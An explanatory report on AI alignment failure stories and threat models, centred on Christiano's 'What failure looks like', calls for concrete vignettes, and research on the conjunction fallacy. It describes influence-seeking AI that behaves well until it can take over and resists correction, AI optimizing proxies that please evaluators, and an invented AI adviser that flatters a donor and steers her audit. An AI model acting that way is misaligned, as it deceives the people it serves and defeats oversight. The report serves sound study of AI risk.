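# The case for writing concrete AI alignment failure stories, and whether the stories delivered

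## What is an AI alignment failure story, and what makes one concrete?

An AI alignment failure story describes, step by step, how the development of artificial intelligence leads to a catastrophe that its developers did not intend. The genre developed on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, and on the Alignment Forum, its sister site for technical research. Between about 2019 and 2022, several writers there asked for more of these stories and for more detail in them. Some of the resulting stories are vignettes, a term used on the forums for short, plausible future histories of AI that may end well or badly.

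### Alignment, misalignment and takeoff

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, and an alignment plan is a proposed method for doing so. Alignment is hard because developers shape a modern AI system's behaviour indirectly, rather than writing it line by line. They choose an objective, which is in effect a score for the system's outputs, and an automatic training procedure adjusts the system until it scores well.

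Outer misalignment means that this objective differs from what people want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained AI systems on people's feedback about their answers. The training rewarded approval rather than correctness, so the systems became better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

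Inner misalignment means the AI learns a goal that differs from the objective. In another experiment from the same source, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The reward for collecting coins was correct, but during training "get the coin" and "go to that spot" earned the same score, and the agent learned the wrong one.

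*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the inner and outer labels, but it defines "inner" more narrowly. In that paper, the inner problem arises only when the trained system itself searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well by a criterion of its own. The coin experiment counts as inner misalignment only in the looser sense, which does not depend on how the agent works inside.

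Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a fast takeoff, a laboratory's system might be about as capable as its staff on Friday and impossible for anyone to stop by Monday. In a slow takeoff, AI spreads through the economy over years while economic growth speeds up. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (AI Impacts, 2020) describes two ways to distinguish them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

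A "slow" takeoff in a failure story usually takes years. World output now takes about 25 years to double, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an upheaval. Bostrom might well have called it moderate.

### What separates a story from its neighbours

The forums use the word "story" broadly. LessWrong's *AI Risk Concrete Stories* page lists more than forty posts, including a news item about a British prime minister's meeting with Joe Biden. The site's *Threat Models (AI)* page also defines a threat model as a story. The distinctions still matter, because a reader has to check each kind of writing differently.

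A threat model is an account of one way AI could cause catastrophe, stated as a set of assumptions. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Rohin Shah of DeepMind split it into a development model, which covers how powerful AI gets built, and a risk model, which covers how that AI then causes a catastrophe. Shah complained that people tended to have only one. The old picture of a machine that maximises some quantity, and so grabs power and resources, has a risk model but doesn't explain how anyone would come to build the machine. "Keep scaling up language models" is a development model without a risk model. A failure story needs both, told in order as a series of events involving people.

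An argument gives reasons for a conclusion, and a forecast puts a number on it. Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* does both. As DeepMind's safety team summarised it in *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), Carlsmith broke the case for AI catastrophe into six claims, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and multiplied them to reach about 5% by 2070. A sceptic can dispute any of the six numbers, but the report has no specific scenario to question, such as one at a bank where the sceptic could ask why the compliance officer didn't notice. The DeepMind team listed the lack of a development model among the report's weaknesses and said it made concrete research questions hard to draw from the report.

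Fiction written to entertain also has characters and events, but they don't have to be as plausible. A thriller may have engineers ignore an alarm just because the plot needs them to. That would be a flaw in a failure story, because its writer is claiming that people in that position, with those incentives, really might ignore it.

In this report, a story is concrete to the extent that it is specific about who does what, when and why, so that a reader can object to a particular step.

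### "What failure looks like"

Much of the later writing starts from *What failure looks like*, a post that Christiano, then at OpenAI, published on 17 March 2019. It gives a two-part picture of failure that is more realistic than the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Christiano thought failure would probably not look like that stereotype, though he added that a fast enough takeoff would bring his expectations closer to it. He also said that none of the concerns in the post were new.

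Part I is about measurement. Suppose someone wants Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many messages, see which ones work and use those more. Helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder to do this way, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. Trial and error works for goals that people can measure over short periods, and machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale. So AI widens the existing gap between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, or between raising people's stated satisfaction and improving their lives.

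In the story Christiano called "going out with a whimper", institutions hand more and more decisions to systems that optimize measurable proxies for what people want. At first people notice the distortions and fix them, but making the fixes becomes too complicated for human judgement, so people automate that too, again with measurable targets. Countries that hold back fall behind economically and militarily. Many people sense a problem, but the figures look good and people do get richer for a while, so there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

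Part II adds systems that seek influence. Training searches through a vast number of possible behaviours and keeps whatever scores well. A system that sought influence for its own ends would score well too, because doing what the trainers reward is a good way to be given more to do. Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce such a system. It might happen often because influence is useful for very many different goals, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes systems gradually, so a system might settle into roughly the right behaviour before it was sophisticated enough to scheme.

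In Christiano's "going out with a bang" story, influence-seeking systems are hard to remove once they exist, because any test of whether they seem trustworthy rewards them for seeming so. Early on they make themselves useful. Occasionally one fails visibly, as when an automated corporation takes money and disappears. If people handle the small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one to learn from. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack strikes when society can no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. Some systems stop behaving as intended, which worsens the crisis and leads more systems to do the same. Christiano also allowed for a quiet version in which, for example, generals one day give an order and nothing happens.

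Both parts can end in AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals people would reject make the most important decisions. Part I is mostly a story of outer misalignment and Part II of inner misalignment, though the post came out three months before Hubinger and colleagues' paper and uses neither term. These labels fit loosely in places. The DeepMind reviewers noted that Christiano's follow-up comments suggest he imagined some power-seeking in Part I too, while many readers see none.

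Near the end of his post, Christiano admits that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely." This problem applies to the whole genre. Every added detail is one more thing that has to come true, so a detailed account can never be more probable than a vaguer account that it implies. People often judge the detailed version more likely anyway, an error that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Christiano therefore kept the post general, and wrote that his worry did not depend on a detailed story about how machine learning works.

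### One sentence, written out

The result is more concrete than Carlsmith's six claims but much less detailed than a case history. A later review on LessWrong called it "light on concrete details", and the DeepMind team objected that Part II does not specify which systems people have automated or how those systems go wrong, which makes the final cascade hard to assess.

Other stories vary in how concrete they are. Ajeya Cotra's 2022 account follows one company training one model, called Alex, through named stages. Andrew Critch's 2021 "Production Web" describes companies automating themselves out of human control, but uses the placeholder "$JOBTYPE" instead of naming a profession. Critch left the profession unspecified because he argued that the outcome would be the same whichever jobs were automated first.

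The distance between two points on the scale is easiest to see in a single passage. In Part I, Christiano wrote that investors will try to use their profits to affect the world, and will end up "surrounded by advisors who manipulate them into thinking they've had an impact". Here is one way to fill that in, with invented people, firms and dates:

> In March 2031 Ines Okafor, who made a fortune from shares in a logistics company, decides to spend $40 million a year on cutting child deaths from malaria in one province. She hires Halden, a wealth-management firm, whose AI adviser picks the charities and sends her a report each month. Every quarter Halden retrains the adviser on the ratings clients give their reports and the share of clients who renew. Good news gets better ratings than bad news. By 2033 the adviser has moved most of her money to charities that count bed nets handed out, since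 they always have progress to show, and has dropped the one that counted deaths. In June 2034 the health ministry publishes figures showing that deaths have not fallen. In its next report, the adviser correctly calls the figures incomplete but omits that the gaps are too small to matter. Okafor asks for an outside check. The adviser suggests three auditors, all of whom have praised its choices before. The one she hires visits villages from a list that the largest charity supplied. In January 2035 she renews her contract and tells an interviewer that the programme has saved nine thousand children.

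In Christiano's sentence the word "manipulate" does nearly all the work. The long version has to replace it with events, and each event is open to attack. Why doesn't a rival firm win Okafor's business by offering audited death counts? Would someone that rich really not send an employee to look? Neither objection gets any grip on the original. To hold up, the detailed version has to answer at least these questions, all of which Christiano could leave open:

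- What number does the training push up, and who chose it?
- Does the adviser drift towards whatever pleases clients, or does it plan to deceive them? Drift makes this an outer failure. A plan in the service of some goal of its own would make it an inner one. The passage above reads as drift.
- Why do honest advisers lose customers to flattering ones?
- Who is in a position to notice first, and what does that person do next?
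- What can AI do in 2031, and what can it not yet do?
- When the truth comes out, why can't Okafor, or a regulator, reverse course?
- How many investors are in her position, and how does a great deal of wasted money turn into a catastrophe?

The last two items are the hard ones. For *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020), Sam Clarke spent about 70 hours on Part I, mostly on why nobody reverses course. Clarke suggested five mechanisms that could prevent a reversal. Anyone who gives up the AI systems loses ground to those who keep them. People who profit from the systems lobby against restrictions. People honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong, because the metrics look good. Society comes to depend on the systems and stops teaching humans the skills to replace them. The systems also resist correction.

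Clarke found Part I compatible with outcomes ranging from slow human extinction to a world much better than today's that only falls short of what it could have been. That range is wide for a post about catastrophe, and it is easy to miss until someone tries to write the story's ending.

Clarke also gave a real example, CompStat, which American police departments use to track crime figures that affect officers' pay and promotion. In New York one year, reported crime was down 80%, but officers said in interviews that the true fall was about 40%. Clarke's source was a podcast, so these numbers may be unreliable. People eventually caught the misreporting, but Clarke argued that they might not catch an AI system doing the same, because AI systems are harder to inspect than human institutions.

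Shah replied that AI systems are easier to inspect than the humans they would replace, and that the comparison depends on whether AI replaces single workers or whole institutions. Clarke had been picturing whole institutions, but agreed that Part I sounds more like single workers and admitted being confused about what that would look like. Concreteness makes this kind of exchange possible, because Shah could object to one step and Clarke could then see that the picture behind it was unclear.

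### Where the forums stood in 2019

Christiano's post was thin, but there were few others like it. Richard Ngo's *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) traced the field's founding thesis to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, and noted that Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson disputed its assumption of a very fast, discontinuous rise in AI's abilities. A few months later, Tom Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* explained how much the argument in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* depended on that assumption. In that argument, a sudden jump lets one system outclass all its rivals, stops people from learning by trial and error, and allows a system to behave well until it can win. Without the jump, weaker systems would presumably try to deceive people first, and get caught.

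The detailed story depended on a premise that a growing number of people rejected, and Adamczewski observed that the gradual alternatives were generally less detailed. Readers asked in the comments why, if AI improves gradually, people would not fix the misalignment early, while the systems are still weak. One commenter improvised a one-paragraph answer in which accidents worsen for years, people quarrel bitterly over what to do about them, and some countries impose bans while others accelerate, until one accident is too big. The commenter added, "I haven't thought about the issue super-carefully".

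## Who asked for more failure stories, and what reasons did they give?

Between 2019 and 2022, people who wanted more failure stories said so in passing, in a question to another researcher, a workshop invitation, a project page, the preface to a story, or one line in a list of research ideas. Most gave their reasons in a sentence or two, and nobody seems to have written a whole post arguing for such stories. Several of these people worked together, so the calls made in 2021 were not fully independent of each other.

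### From a complaint to a workshop

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford who doubted the classic arguments for AI risk, made an early complaint about missing detail in a podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). According to the summary by 80,000 Hours, the careers-advice organisation that produces the podcast, he thought most arguments for an accidental AI catastrophe relied on toy thought experiments and fuzzy concepts such as "optimisation power". He was not sure these should count as strong evidence. He also noted that there was little to read on the subject beyond Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays.

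Garfinkel does not seem to have asked for stories. He was complaining about arguments, and a tighter argument would have answered the complaint as well as a story would. He later presented a story of his own in *Catastrophic Risks from Unsafe AI*, a talk at a London conference that used a concrete scenario to describe how dangerous capabilities and misalignment might emerge (Garfinkel, 2023).

Christiano introduced *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) as the latest in a long series of gradually improving attempts, and said he was still trying to think through what he expected to happen if alignment turned out to be hard. In the story, alignment is somewhat harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than in his best guess. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count.

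Also in April 2021, Neel Nanda, who was new to the field, was surprised at how little people had written about concrete threat models for AI catastrophe. He asked Christiano why in an open question-and-answer thread. He also asked which compelling threat models still lacked a good public account, and whether any neglected ones would change what alignment researchers work on. The first reason Christiano guessed at was that anything concrete will almost certainly be wrong. He added that it was unclear what anyone would do with such a story.

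That last remark surprised Nanda, who had assumed that researchers usually chose their work with some failure in mind. He expected someone who fears a world run by AI systems that no human can follow to do different research from someone who fears a single machine maximising a subtly wrong objective. Nanda had asked about threat models, and Christiano had answered mostly about stories. Christiano pointed out the difference himself, but much of the later discussion did not clearly distinguish threat models from stories.

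Two months later, AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI might develop, invited people to an online event on 25 and 26 June 2021 to write plausible future histories of the world and criticise one another's. Katja Grace and Daniel Kokotajlo organised it, based on an idea from John Salvatier, and Kokotajlo's employer, the Center on Long-Term Risk, supported the work. Participants didn't need literary talent or realistic views about the future, and they could criticise stories without writing any. They could come on the Friday if they considered this work, or on the Saturday if they considered it play.

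The organisers asked for plausibility, not catastrophe, and said participants would come away with a better understanding of their own views about how the development of advanced AI might go.

### Kokotajlo's preface and the five purposes

On 6 August 2021, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, the history of 2022 to 2026 that he had written for the workshop. Its preface, which is less than a page long, is the closest thing to a manifesto from these years.

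Kokotajlo first argued that trying to write down a concrete example sometimes teaches the writer something, for instance that a possibility is more or less plausible than it had seemed. He also thought that in serious conversations about the future, people discussed whether economic growth would accelerate, or whether one AI project or many would lead, but hardly anyone described what a given year would be like. He called vignettes a neglected complement to those discussions.

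Kokotajlo's most distinctive reason was that most authors start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events don't unfold toward a chosen ending. So he wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 taking that history as given, and so on for later years. He planned to continue until the story reached extinction, utopia or whatever else it led to, and he published the first five years early so that readers' comments could help with the rest.

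Kokotajlo also had informal evidence of demand. Various people seemed to have found Christiano's "tales of doom" helpful, though Kokotajlo wanted more from them because they gave no dates or durations and hardly any numbers. He also quoted Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, who wanted somebody to write a trajectory giving world GDP for every year from then until an "insane intelligence explosion". Shlegeris said he did not know how to "write even one of those for anything except a ridiculously fast takeoff".

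Kokotajlo ended the preface by asking other people to write vignettes. He offered them advice and another workshop, and said that the Center on Long-Term Risk wanted a collection to use in its strategy discussions. He fully expected events to diverge quickly from his account. He challenged anyone who later criticized his judgement for this to show a vignette they had written in 2021 that was as detailed as his and more accurate.

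In October the organisers' side of the effort got a page of its own. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), posted after two small workshops, lists five purposes:

- to check that abstract views about the future of AI have plausible concrete versions, especially the extinction scenarios that people hypothesise and the safe scenarios that they propose
- to develop better intuitions by thinking scenarios through concretely
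- to notice themes that recur across stories and may deserve wider thought
- to fill out the range of plausible futures with illustrations, and so reduce bias in thinking about the future
- to keep a collection that others can use for these or other ends.

The June invitation, the August preface and the October page therefore came from one collaboration, and Kokotajlo was involved in at least two of them. The view they share, that writing stories teaches the writer something, is that of a few colleagues who had tried it and said an earlier trial was fun.

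### Nanda's overview and Soares's bad plan

Nanda came back to the subject in an overview of alignment research, part of which he published in December 2021. The longer draft, *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, sorts the field by what motivates the work. One common approach starts from a threat model. Researchers extrapolate from present-day AI to specific stories of how it could cause a catastrophe, identify the problems that make those failures more likely, and try to solve those problems now.

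Nanda granted that it is very hard to be specific about the future without being "wildly off". He was still keen on writing specific stories, because research on a technology that does not exist yet easily meanders, and a story gives it direction. In the published version he warned about the conjunction fallacy, and said that this was why he tried to reduce each threat model to a short set of assumptions. He wanted stories mainly as a starting point, and preferred to reason from those assumptions.

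Nanda supported the claim that a flawed story can still be worth having by citing Nate Soares's *Dive in*, an essay advising people who want to do something important but cannot commit to anything. Soares, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment group that Yudkowsky co-founded, asks the reader to imagine two high-school students. Alice plans to join a certain company, learn a skill that will get her into a better one, rise until she has enough influence to sit on a United Nations committee, and eventually become president of the United Nations. Bob tells her that this will never work and that the UN has no real power anyway. He intends to improve his general abilities and wait for a better plan.

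Soares agrees with Bob that Alice's plan is silly, but still bets on Alice to do more good. She will be out meeting people and running into obstacles, so she will get dozens of chances to discover the problem and replace the plan, while Bob waits at home and gets none. Soares's real-world example is GiveWell, which Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky founded in 2007 to evaluate charities working on global health and poverty. A critic could have told them, perhaps correctly, that other causes mattered more, but it was the founders who learned how charity works, built a team, and later ran a much larger project that also took on riskier causes. Soares concludes that the quality of the first plan matters much less than people expect, as long as the plan is concrete and the person holding it can change their mind.

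This argument applies better to the research that AI stories inspire than to the stories themselves. Alice's bad plan improves because she runs into problems within weeks. A story about 2035 can't be tested that way until 2035, and if the story is about extinction, nobody can revise it afterwards. But a researcher who believes that training will give AI systems goals their makers did not intend can build a small experiment to look for this, like the one with the coin, and that experiment can fail next month. It tests only one step in the story, but it is the kind of collision with reality that Soares had in mind. Critics in a comment thread are a weaker substitute, since they can be wrong about the future in the same way as the author.

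### Ngo's scenario without an argument

In August 2022 Richard Ngo, by then at OpenAI, listed 26 pieces of work he would love to see in *Some conceptual alignment research projects* (Ngo, 2022). Most are technical, such as a paper that sets up toy examples of deceptive AI, but the fourth is a short takeover scenario. Ngo wanted it to cover all the key points of Karnofsky's recent essay arguing that AI systems could defeat all of humanity combined, but "not phrased as an argument, just phrased as a possible scenario". He explained in a parenthesis that he did not think anyone could make the argument rigorously in so little space.

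The responses show how hard it was to get what he asked for. One reader answered the fourth item with a flowchart of how hundreds of millions of AI systems might be deployed in a world much like the present one. Another, who didn't mention that item, improvised something closer to a story. An AI covertly takes over the internet within hours to deal with any rival AIs. It then shows people a thriving society of "uploads", supposedly human minds running on computers, and most of humanity happily uploads itself, which in fact means dying. Someone replied that an AI that capable would have little need to exploit people.

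Karnofsky himself came close a few months later with *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (Karnofsky, 2023), which tells a couple of stylised stories. He told readers that the piece was more about visualising possibilities than giving arguments, and referred them to the rest of his series for the arguments.

*Seeking tangible examples of AI catastrophes* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is entirely an appeal for scenarios that a journalist could put in *The New York Times*, *Vox* or *Fox News*. Its author had looked at four well-known introductions to AI risk and found none of their examples short, tangible and compelling enough for the general public. One commenter called this the wrong thing to look for, because most of the danger probably lies in events that would not make an intelligible story.

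### The reasons, and what each one predicts

These people wanted different kinds of stories. Ngo wanted a scenario that was possible. Shlegeris wanted one that was plausible and consistent from year to year. Kokotajlo tried to write the most realistic one he could. An event that contradicts Kokotajlo's scenario is at least weak evidence against it, but almost nothing short of a proof of impossibility would refute the kind Ngo wanted.

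Their reasons overlap only in part, and nobody gave all of them.

| Reason for writing stories | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| Detail exposes hidden assumptions | AI Impacts, Kokotajlo, Shlegeris, Christiano |
| A story shows where a plan would break | AI Impacts, briefly |
| A story gives outsiders something to picture | Ngo, by implication; *Seeking tangible examples of AI catastrophes* |
| A story gives research a direction | Nanda |
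| Many stories together reduce bias | AI Impacts |
| Writing forwards keeps the ending from dictating the plot | Kokotajlo |

The reason with the broadest support is that concrete stories expose hidden assumptions. Someone can say "AI will gradually take over the economy and nobody will stop it" without deciding who "nobody" includes. Christiano told Nanda that a concrete story shows a whole set of guesses and how they could lead to a good or bad outcome. Shlegeris's demand for yearly GDP figures is a stricter version of the same test. If AI does half of all office work by 2030, output should rise sharply, and the writer then has to explain what the tax authorities and the newly unemployed did in 2031. A story about a very fast takeoff avoids this difficulty because it has almost no intermediate period to describe, which may be why it was the only kind Shlegeris could write.

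If this reason is right, writers should be able to name beliefs they dropped or revised because of the exercise. The check that AI Impacts described should also fail sometimes, because some abstract views should turn out to have no plausible concrete version. The second prediction is harder to meet, since a resourceful writer can probably find a story for nearly any view. If every view passes the check, passing is only weak evidence for a view.

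These texts offer surprisingly little support for the claim that stories reveal which alignment plans break. The support comes mostly from a parenthetical remark in which AI Impacts listed "proposed safe scenarios" among the views that need checking. Nanda's passage is about a different use, finding problems to work on, and Shah's talk argued for threat models rather than stories. If the claim is true, there should be some plan whose supporters changed or abandoned it after a story showed them the step where it would fail. Finding a story in which a plan fails would not be enough, because an author can make any plan fail in a story.

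The public was not a main audience in 2021 either. Christiano acknowledged in his answer to Nanda that such stories might help sceptics, but the workshop and the project page were for people already thinking about AI. Ngo seemed to have in mind a reader with time for only a few pages, though he did not say who. The 2024 appeal explicitly states that the purpose of stories is to make the danger tangible, and LessWrong now lists this as a common use of the genre.

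One objection to Ngo's reason is that if a few pages are too short for a rigorous argument, they are also too short for a rigorous story, so the switch may just free the writer from having to prove anything. But a story that claims only to be possible claims less, and a few pages might be enough to support that. Which of these happens depends on what readers take away. If stories help outsiders, we should expect journalists and officials to use them. We should also expect people who have read a story to be better at explaining how a catastrophe could happen than people who have read an argument of the same length. Alarm alone would not show that stories help, because a thriller can also alarm readers.

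If stories gave research a direction, as Nanda hoped, researchers should be able to point to projects that began with a particular story and kept some of their value when the story's details turned out wrong. These two conditions are in tension. Nanda observed that many ways of addressing a specific threat model seem useful whichever threat model is correct. The more this is true of a project, the less the story had to do with choosing it, and people who had never read the story might have started the same work.

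To correct bias, a collection of stories should include good endings as well as bad ones, and futures that its contributors had not already been discussing. AI Impacts gave correcting bias as a purpose, but it planned to write its drafts with no systematic way of choosing an unbiased selection of scenarios. Volunteers at a workshop on AI futures will tend to write about the futures that already worry them. This also makes it harder to interpret any recurring themes, which the project hoped to notice. A shared theme, such as a breakdown of trust in news, may be informative if the writers have not read each other's work, but it may only reflect their discussions if they have spent two days reading and criticising one another's drafts.

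If Kokotajlo is right to prefer writing forwards, histories written year by year should match later events better than stories built back from a catastrophe, and some of them should end somewhere the writer had not planned. Both predictions are unusually easy to test, at least in principle. But each year in such a history builds on the invented year before it, so a mistake about 2022 carries through into everything after it. Writing forwards also doesn't remove the influence of an author's existing beliefs, such as a decade-old conviction that AI will probably end in disaster.

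## If a detailed story is almost certainly wrong, why write one?

In his answer to Nanda, Christiano guessed at five reasons why there are so few concrete stories. First, a concrete story is almost certain to be wrong, so people write vaguer ones that have a better chance of describing reality. Second, the benefit of writing one is unclear, and most researchers have another project whose benefit they can explain. Third, any detailed story written in a reasonable amount of time will look obviously wrong to someone with the right background. Publishing it anyway is demoralising, especially if people hold the mistake against the author's whole view. Fourth, the work is slow and hard. Fifth, many of the people most interested in the future expect a very fast takeoff, which leaves less to describe, and they may feel that others have already described most of it.

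The last three reasons explain why writers hold back, but they don't show that the stories would be worthless. The third counts in favour of writing if the aim is to expose hidden assumptions, because an expert who spots the mistake gives the author what they wanted. The second is a fair question about each proposed use of a story. The first is a correct but limited claim about probability.

### Eight steps at 80 per cent

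The invented story of Ines Okafor and her malaria charities has about eight main steps, from the retraining of her AI adviser on client ratings to the renewal of her contract. Suppose each step has an 80% chance of happening, given that all the earlier ones did. The chance of the whole sequence is then 0.8^8, or about 17%. The steps don't have to be independent, because each 80% already takes the earlier steps into account. For the story to be more likely than not, each step would need a chance of about 92%. If the dates, the $40 million a year and the name Okafor also have to be right, the probability is practically zero.

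So the story fails as a forecast, as would nearly any story detailed enough to be worth arguing about. It is still useful as an example of a class of outcomes, such as rich donors losing track of what their money does because their AI advisers tell them what they like to hear. Whether Okafor herself would waste her money doesn't matter. Road engineers likewise learn from studying a motorway pile-up, even though that exact crash was very improbable the day before it happened.

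The engineers know that such crashes occur because the pile-up happened, whereas the writer of a failure story has to give some reason to think this class of failure is likely enough to worry about. That likelihood depends on what happens when a step fails. Suppose Okafor distrusts the suggested auditors and sends an employee instead, but the employee lets the adviser plan the trip. The step failed, but the result is the same. If a substitute like this turns up half the time, each stage is 90% likely to keep events on course, and the chance that all eight do is 43%. If substitutes turn up three-quarters of the time, that chance rises to 66%.

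The story can't show which of these figures is right, because it follows one path and leaves out the alternatives. Clarke's five mechanisms, such as competition and lobbying, are meant to cover those alternatives. If they generally stop people from reversing course, it hardly matters which auditor Okafor hired. Otherwise, one honest auditor would be enough to prevent the failure in this story, and the same would be true of the next story.

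A writer also has to show that the sample is typical in whatever respect readers will act on. If most misleading advisers plan to deceive, rather than drift towards what clients like, a reader who fixes the rating system has missed the main cause. Good outcomes also form classes, and a story in which a rival firm wins Okafor's business by offering audited death counts is just as improbable in its details. The low probability of each story therefore doesn't show which class is larger.

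### What detail does to a reader's judgement

Readers don't usually think of added detail as making a story less likely. In the best-known demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had been deeply concerned with discrimination as a student. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent of people chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* disputes that this is usually an error, since people know very little about Linda and the experimenters might know more.

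That defence is less convincing for the pair's forecasting experiments, published in 1983. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, they questioned 115 participants, mostly professional analysts, many of whom used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion. In his LessWrong post *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky notes that each group saw only one statement, so the first group can't have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion". He then asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

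The effect also holds when money is at stake. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to choose one of three sequences and offered them $25 if it came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front, which can only make it less likely. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, which looked more like what such a die would produce.

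Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. In another experiment, students ranked the likelihood of several conclusions a police investigation of a businessman might reach. Some students' lists included "killed one of his employees", while others' included "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police". On average, the version with the motive was ranked as more likely. Failure stories include many such motives because a good story has to explain why people with ordinary incentives let a disaster happen. Explaining a step this way opens it to criticism but also makes it more persuasive.

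Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios exaggerate the likelihood of some outcomes but not others. They argued that scenarios favour an outcome that takes a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan failing. An AI takeover fits both descriptions. It will probably seem likelier than it is in a story about an AI carrying out its scheme, but it may seem less likely than it is in a story about a laboratory's safety plan failing, because that story shows only one of the many ways the plan could fail.

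### Imagining an event, and explaining it

A story can make an event seem more likely even without a conjunction. In Carroll (1978), *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, though the two groups did not differ in the record they predicted for the team. Asking students to explain the event as well as imagine it made no further difference.

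Explaining why an event might happen can make people think it more likely, even when they know it is made up. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a 1977 experiment in which participants read psychiatric patients' case histories and explained why a patient might later have, for instance, committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. They came to think the event more likely, although they knew it was hypothetical. In other research the paper reviews, people who had explained a theory about society were still more confident in it a week later.

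Imagining an event doesn't always make it seem more likely. In *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies*, Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues (2026) had some of 187 students vividly imagine achieving nine of their own goals, three times each. This did not raise their estimates of their chances of success. The students had presumably thought about their goals many times before, which may be why. Most readers of a failure story have never pictured an AI takeover, so the older experiments are probably a better guide to how they will react.

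### When experts work through scenarios

One remedy is to imagine many futures instead of one, which was among AI Impacts' reasons for collecting vignettes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested a similar approach during his almost 20-year study of political experts' forecasts. In one exercise, around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, he asked experts whether Canada would break up. They first gave probabilities for the basic outcomes. They then worked through branching scenarios that combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony, and gave a probability to each branch.

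Exactly one branch can come true, so the probabilities should add up to 1. Collins reports that in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, the experts' probabilities added up to 1 for the basic question, but to 1.58 on average for the branches. The total was 2.09 for "foxes", who draw on many ideas and readily change their minds, and who were normally better forecasters than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. When Tetlock had the experts adjust their numbers to add up to 1, the foxes did not return to their original estimates, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. Econlib (2006) adds that the exercise, which Tetlock also ran on the future of Japan's economy, raised the experts' probabilities for events that did not happen, and that foxes who specialised in the topic did worst.

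This is a problem for a forum whose members know the subject well and try hard to be open-minded. They may judge each scenario they work through to be more likely without judging any other to be less likely. In a discussion published by Edge, Tetlock described the danger as giving "too much probability to too many possibilities". But he also thought scenarios could help people look back on events. Imagining how the past could have gone differently reminds them how uncertain they were, which counteracts the feeling that they knew all along what would happen.

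Scenario work can avoid this problem. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, describes a later project that gave forecasters less than an hour of training a year in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. The scenario training taught them to explore their assumptions, consider best and worst cases, and make sure the probabilities of all the options added up to 100%. Collins calls the programme a rare case in which training people to overcome their biases improved their judgements. A collection of vignettes usually doesn't include this check on probabilities, so a reader can find each of ten vignettes fairly plausible without noticing that the ten impressions can't all be right.

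### Good-story bias

Writers may also choose the wrong stories. Bostrom called this good-story bias in *Existential Risks*. People get much of their sense of what is realistic from films, television and novels, which leave out futures that would make dull stories. Bostrom's example is humanity suddenly going extinct, without warning and without another civilisation to replace it. That might be much more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots, but it would make a poor film. According to LessWrong's *Good-Story Bias* page, people shape predictions to sound good as stories, though real events need not.

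Bostrom advised putting more weight on boring possibilities and less on dramatic ones. This adjustment undermines the claim that a published story is representative of its class. It doesn't make catastrophe as a whole less likely, and Bostrom thought it might make catastrophe more likely.

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* resists the bias better than most. It has no hero or villain, and for most of the story people grow richer and healthier while understanding less and less of the automated economy around them. Even so, Christiano chose to write about AI systems that keep trying to make things look good to humans and have no secret goals, partly because that made "a simpler story without more moving parts". Christiano also mentioned a messier family of futures, in which AI systems commit widespread fraud, people shout at one another and civilisation falls apart much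 earlier. These futures seemed likely to Christiano and worth fleshing out, but the post doesn't do so.

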